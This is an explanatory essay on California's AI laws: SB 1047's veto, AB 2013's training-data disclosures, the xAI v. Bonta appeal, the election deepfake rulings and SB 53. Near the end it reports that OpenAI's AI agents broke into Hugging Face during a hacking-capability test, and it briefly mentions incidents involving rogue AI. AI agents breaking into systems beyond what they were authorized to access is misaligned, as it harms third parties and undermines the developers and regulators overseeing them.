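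Like SB 1047, AB 2013 ignores where a system is used. It requires the same kind of summary for a medical chatbot and a limerick generator. TechNet's coalition had made this complaint about AB 2013, and Newsom signed it anyway. Perhaps he thought a uniform rule was acceptable if it was cheap to follow, but then cost would explain much of why he signed one bill and vetoed the other.

Newsom's last objection was about evidence. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. Wiener answered that leading AI researchers had helped write the bill and that it was absurd to call it unscientific. But equally prominent researchers opposed the bill, so his answer doesn't settle the matter.

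A better reply is that the tests and incident reports required by SB 1047 would have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted. Newsom signed SB 896 on the day of the veto. The Office of the Governor of California said this law would expand the state's study of AI threats to infrastructure, including "mass casualty events". He evidently took the danger seriously enough to have state officials study it, but not enough to impose SB 1047's duties on developers.

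Newsom's later conduct suggests that he did not hold every rule to this standard. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that an executive order he signed 18 months after the veto lacked the analysis he had demanded of SB 1047. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September 2026, after alarm over incidents involving rogue AI, he ordered new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047. That order fits his original argument better, because by then he could cite actual incidents.

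### Competing explanations

California's preference for transparency bills over stricter ones doesn't fully explain the outcomes, since some stricter bills became law and several disclosure bills failed. AB 2013, SB 942 and AB 2355 were transparency bills that passed, but Newsom also signed AB 2839, which bans some election deepfakes, and SB 926, which makes it a crime to distribute certain sexual ones. AB 3204 would have created a register of organizations that train AI on personal data and required them to pay an annual fee and list the kinds of information they used. It died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which AB 2013 did not have to go through. AB 3211, on marking AI-generated content, passed the Assembly 62–0 and had OpenAI's support, but the session ended without a final vote in the Senate.

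Neither bill reached Newsom, so they are evidence about the Legislature, not about him. None of the three AI bills he vetoed was mainly about disclosure. He may well have found transparency bills easier to sign, but three vetoes are too few to establish a rule.

Newsom's own explanation was that he had signed bills about "specific, known risks". This fits the deepfake bills well, since deepfakes had already hurt people and misled voters. It fits AB 2013 reasonably well, since biased training data and copyright disputes were familiar problems by 2024. It doesn't account for his other two vetoes, of SB 892 and SB 1220, because those bills dealt with state purchasing and call-center jobs, which were hardly speculative subjects.

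The role of cost in these decisions is harder to judge. Committee staff called AB 2013's requirements "modest", a word that would not have fit SB 1047's, but only a few rich companies would have had to pay to comply with SB 1047. In his veto message, Newsom mentioned the danger of holding back innovation but did not estimate the cost of compliance.

Liability is a more plausible explanation, because SB 1047 carried much heavier penalties than AB 2013. Newsom did not object to those penalties in his veto message, where he called for "severe consequences for bad actors", and he also signed SB 942, which includes daily fines. But SB 53, the frontier bill he signed in 2025, dropped liability provisions, as Winshell reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). SB 53 kept the computing threshold, so the legal consequences of SB 1047 may have mattered more to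 its fate than its way of measuring size, although other things had also changed by 2025.

Winshell also reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53. In 2024 lobbyists had tried to change or stop both AB 2013 and SB 1047, but SB 1047 had much more powerful opponents. They included some of the richest companies in the world and the most powerful California Democrat in Congress, while AB 2013's remaining opponents were three trade associations. Newsom notes early in his veto message that California is home to 32 of the 50 leading AI companies, so he was clearly thinking about their interests, but this doesn't prove that those interests changed his decision. SB 1047 also had influential supporters, and a governor who sincerely disliked the bill would have written much the same message.

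Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, accused Newsom of signing the weaker bills. That is a fair description of his choice between AB 2013 and SB 1047, but it is less fair to the election bills, since AB 2655 and AB 2839 heavily restricted what people and platforms could publish. It also leaves out the Legislature's role, because Irwin had weakened AB 2013 before it reached Newsom.

Weakening a bill was also not enough to save it. Wiener made large concessions on SB 1047 in August and won over Anthropic, but most of the big developers still faced new duties and kept objecting. Irwin's amendment exempted whole industries from AB 2013, so those industries had no reason to keep fighting it.

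The votes don't show which explanation is right. Fifteen Assembly members did not vote on SB 1047, and some legislators abstain to avoid going on record against a colleague's bill. Newsom's veto message gives the reasons he was willing to defend in public, but it doesn't mention AB 2013. The best-supported explanation is that AB 2013 demanded less of companies and faced less opposition. It required them to describe what they had already done, and by September few groups were still fighting it. SB 1047 would have let the state sue the largest developers over how they handled a danger that experts disputed, and most of those developers opposed it.

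## What has happened to the laws since

AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026, and remains in force while Elon Musk's company xAI challenges it in court. A federal judge struck down two of the three election bills, and lawmakers postponed SB 942. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a milder replacement.

### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's public systems in fewer than 300 words. Anthropic's document is longer and goes through the law's topics item by item, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). Neither company names a single dataset. The table compares their answers on five topics. Tokens are the small pieces, such as parts of words, that developers break training data into.

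| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data; data from partners, users and human trainers; synthetic data | Public web pages found by a crawler; data from other companies and some users; synthetic data |
| Amount | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" |
| Copyright | Some data "may be protected by copyright"; some is in the public domain | Some data may be subject to other people's rights; some is in the public domain |
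| Personal information | Some data may include it | Internet data includes it "incidentally" |
| Collection dates | About 2018 to the present | Varies by model; refers readers to each model's own documentation |

Most of this was common knowledge before 2026. AB 2013 requires developers to state whether they bought or licensed data, but OpenAI's mention of data that it "partner[s] with third parties to access" doesn't make this clear. OpenAI also gives 2021 as the year it first used its datasets. It released GPT-3 in 2020, so the date presumably refers only to the newer systems that the law covers.

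Google posted one brief statement for products ranging from advertising to YouTube. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, quote Google as saying that some of its datasets "also include aggregate consumer information and/or personal information". That is a firmer answer than OpenAI's "may include", but a reader still can't tell which products it applies to. xAI's document also names only broad groups of data, such as public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

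In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston suggests that Anthropic's figure of "billions of tokens" is too low by a factor of at least 10,000, since Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. The phrase may not be strictly false, because a trillion is a thousand billion, but a reader would guess far too low. Anthropic also refers readers to its model documentation for collection dates, but Johnston found none in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7. These gaps are serious because dataset size and collection dates are both on AB 2013's list.

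Johnston also points out that Anthropic's disclosure mentions neither its book-scanning project nor the pirated books that came to light in a copyright lawsuit. Anthropic hired Tom Turvey in 2024 to obtain "all the books in the world" for the scanning project. If Anthropic trained any model released since 2022 on books from either source, they belong in the summary. Anthropic could reply, perhaps successfully, that its general statement about intellectual property covers them.

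Johnston's headline complaint, that an AI wrote the document, matters less. The AI detector Pangram classified all of it as AI-generated, and its makers claim a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. The probability that an AI wrote it also depends on what share of such documents AI writes, so that rate alone doesn't support Johnston's figure of 99.99%. In any case, AB 2013 doesn't prohibit using AI to write the summary. Johnston still considers Anthropic's disclosure perhaps the best from the large companies.

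### What a fuller disclosure could do

Even a stricter reading of AB 2013 would not let an author find out whether a company used her book, because the law requires only descriptions of datasets. Shen and colleagues distinguish these descriptions from access to the data. A description can tell an author that a company used books, but to find out whether it used hers, she needs what they call membership access, which lets her submit a document and get a yes or no. Outsiders also can't easily check the descriptions by prompting the finished model, because a model can learn from a text without ever reproducing it.

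Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan tried to give copyright owners a way to find out whether their works were in a developer's training data. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), as introduced, would have let them sue a developer that failed to give them the required notice or list of materials, for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever was greater. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that Mark Gray, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, opposed requiring developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were used at a legislative hearing in December 2025. Gray pointed instead to OpenAI's contracts with news organizations such as the Associated Press, which do little for an illustrator who has no contract.

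The European Union has tried a standard form. Its AI Act requires a separate summary for each general-purpose model, so OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes one model and its later releases, while the company's California page covers all its models together. Maynard compared 11 of these summaries in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. Meta, OpenAI and xAI each reported using all six of the form's categories of data, including licensed data, user data and pages from their own crawlers. Bria, which makes an image model, reported training only on licensed images. A customer who cares about artists' rights can use that difference to choose between products.

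The European form is less useful for comparing the quantity of training data. Its top category starts at 10 trillion tokens and has no upper limit, so Google's Gemini 3 Pro is in the same category as a small open model with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Still, the form has the same boxes for every model, so shoppers can compare models as they would compare food labels. AB 2013 was likened to food labeling, but its free-form summaries lack these standard boxes.

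California could demand more detail under the existing law, but it has been slow to explain what it expects. In January 2026 Sokhansanj reported that the Attorney General had not begun enforcing the law. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the disclosure requirement. Until the state challenges a summary or approves one, other developers have little reason to write more than OpenAI did.

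### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on December 29, 2025. The next day it published its own summary, which it said revealed no trade secrets. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argued that AB 2013 takes the company's property, compels it to speak and is too vague to obey. Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal trial court for the Central District of California, refused the injunction on March 4, 2026.

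Bernal did accept that xAI had standing, the right to bring the case. PPC Land (2026) explains that xAI had complied only in part and the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it, so the risk of enforcement was credible.

The property claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. A trade secret can count as property. xAI argued that developers compete by finding data their rivals lack, and that a public description would give those rivals a "roadmap". Bernal found this argument too abstract. xAI had admitted that many companies' datasets overlap, and it had not alleged that its own were unusual or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

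This is awkward for xAI, which must describe its secrets to protect them. But courts can keep sensitive filings confidential, and a judge can hardly decide whether a disclosure would destroy a secret without knowing roughly what the secret is. Sokhansanj identifies a better argument for xAI, which is that AB 2013 applies to models released before it passed. A company that gathered data in 2021 had more reason to expect confidentiality than one that gathered it after Newsom signed the bill.

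The short summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic weaken xAI's claim, because they suggest that a company can comply without revealing much. If the state accepted them as sufficient, Sokhansanj argues, xAI would have to show why its own disclosure would do it more harm. The state therefore faces a trade-off, because demanding less detail makes AB 2013 easier to defend as constitutional but gives the public less information.

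xAI's free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people to speak as well as its power to silence them. How strictly a court applies that limit depends on the kind of speech. xAI wanted "strict scrutiny", which would require California to show that AB 2013 serves a compelling purpose and is narrowly designed to achieve it. Courts give governments more freedom to regulate commercial speech, which includes much of what companies tell customers about their products.

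Bernal decided that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information they can use to choose between AI models. He applied an intermediate test, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. xAI had argued that consumers care how a model performs, not what it learned from, but Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information. He was less sure that the law met the second requirement, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this claim, but a preliminary injunction required xAI to show that it was *likely* to win.

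Bernal's answer is convincing about what AB 2013 could achieve, but less so about the summaries companies have published, since OpenAI's page would hardly help anyone choose between chatbots. xAI is poorly placed to make this point, though, because its own summary is also vague and it is suing to avoid publishing a more detailed one.

xAI also claimed that the state's real purpose was to attack datasets "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal noted that the phrase came from the California Labor Federation's advocacy for the bill, not from the statute or a legislator. The distinction is fair, but it shouldn't hide the fact that Irwin cared about bias too. A customer may want to know about bias for the same reason she wants to know about any other defect, and AB 2013 doesn't tell developers which views their models should express.

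xAI argued that AB 2013 is vague because it doesn't define "dataset" or "data point" and leaves its list of topics open-ended. Bernal observed that xAI used "dataset" comfortably throughout its own complaint, and he held that an open-ended list can still give fair warning. He deferred the harder question of whether a developer that has licensed another company's system, or built it into its own, must describe the data used to train that system, because xAI had not said that it used such systems.

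### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and Bernal paused his own proceedings. The judges heard arguments on November 18, 2026. They had issued no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI, so companies still have to comply. The appeal is only about temporary relief. Even if xAI loses, it can go on arguing in the trial court that the law is unconstitutional.

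California told the judges that AB 2013 requires factual information that helps people choose a product. Bonta called this "classic commercial speech" in a filing quoted by MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also argued that the summaries help people work out where a system's biases and limitations come from, and that xAI still hadn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. xAI replied that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

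xAI's own European summary weakens that reply a little. In July 2026, two months before making the argument, the company published xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which puts the model's text data in the category above 10 trillion tokens. But a broad category is not a list of websites, and xAI can consistently publish one while fighting the other. Judge Danielle Forrest pressed the state on the same difficulty from the other side by asking where its power to demand information would end. AB 2013's phrase "high-level summary" provides only a partial answer.

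The judges' choice of test could matter more than the fate of AB 2013. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI would endanger California's SB 53 and AI disclosure laws in New York and Illinois. Even the intermediate test that Bernal used would give companies a stronger basis for lawsuits than the lenient test California now wants. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes a brief that supports a relaxed standard for accurate information about commercial products, although the institute is a free-speech organization and might have been expected to worry about compelled speech.

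The court can allow some disclosure requirements and block others. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but blocked it for now from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The judges in xAI's case could similarly allow AB 2013's requirements on simpler topics and block those on more intrusive ones, though they don't have to.

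### Election deepfakes and AI labels

The election bills reached the courts much sooner. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement using an AI imitation of her voice, sued on the day Newsom signed them. One of the bills, AB 2839, banned distributing deceptive election material. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez of the federal trial court for the Eastern District of California called it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and blocked most of it.

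Mendez struck the law down in August 2025. He held that it violated the First Amendment because it restricted political speech based on its content, and California had less drastic ways to protect elections, such as answering false material with true statements. The same month he ruled against AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. Musk's social network X and the video platform Rumble had joined the litigation. Mendez decided their claim under Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so he did not need to rule on the First Amendment.

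These rulings are weak evidence of how AB 2013 will fare. Kohls was an individual mocking a politician, which is the kind of speech courts protect most strongly, while xAI is a company describing its product. AB 2355 was the only one of the three election bills to survive, and the plaintiffs did not challenge it. It was also the only one limited to disclosure, requiring political committees to label their own AI-made advertisements.

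SB 942, on marking AI-generated content, has been delayed but not challenged in court. AB 853, which Newsom signed in October 2025, moved the law's start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026. It also added duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028, much as the failed AB 3211 would have done.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to advise the state on frontier AI. The group's leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. Their June 2025 report recommended more public information about safety practices, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and outside assessments. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to reflect these recommendations, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

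SB 53 keeps SB 1047's computing threshold, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. SB 1047 would have required reports within 72 hours. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

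In SB 53, Wiener dropped the requirements for annual audits and the ability to shut a model down, as well as the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 also lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish, as Sokhansanj notes. AB 2013 has no such exception, which is one reason xAI sued over AB 2013 and not SB 53.

The maximum penalty fell from a share of the model's computing cost to $1 million per violation. But SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because the Attorney General can seek its penalty even if nobody was hurt. A company can be fined for failing to publish its framework or for breaking its own rules.

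Wiener argued that California could encourage AI and still set sensible limits on it. Industry critics said that Congress should act instead, because separate state laws would leave companies with a patchwork of rules. People who worry about catastrophic risk have the opposite complaint, that SB 53 leaves each company to write its own rules. This is the law's main weakness, because a company can choose rules that are easy to follow, and without an audit the state may learn of a violation only from an employee or an accident.

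### California sues OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

SB 1047's supporters had wanted a law requiring developers to take reasonable care before something like this happened. California has sued OpenAI without one, but it is not yet clear that the state can win. SB 1047 would have given the court a legal standard for judging OpenAI's precautions. SB 53 doesn't impose a general duty of care, so California will have to persuade the court that OpenAI had such a duty anyway. The framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish might serve as evidence of what the company thought was safe.
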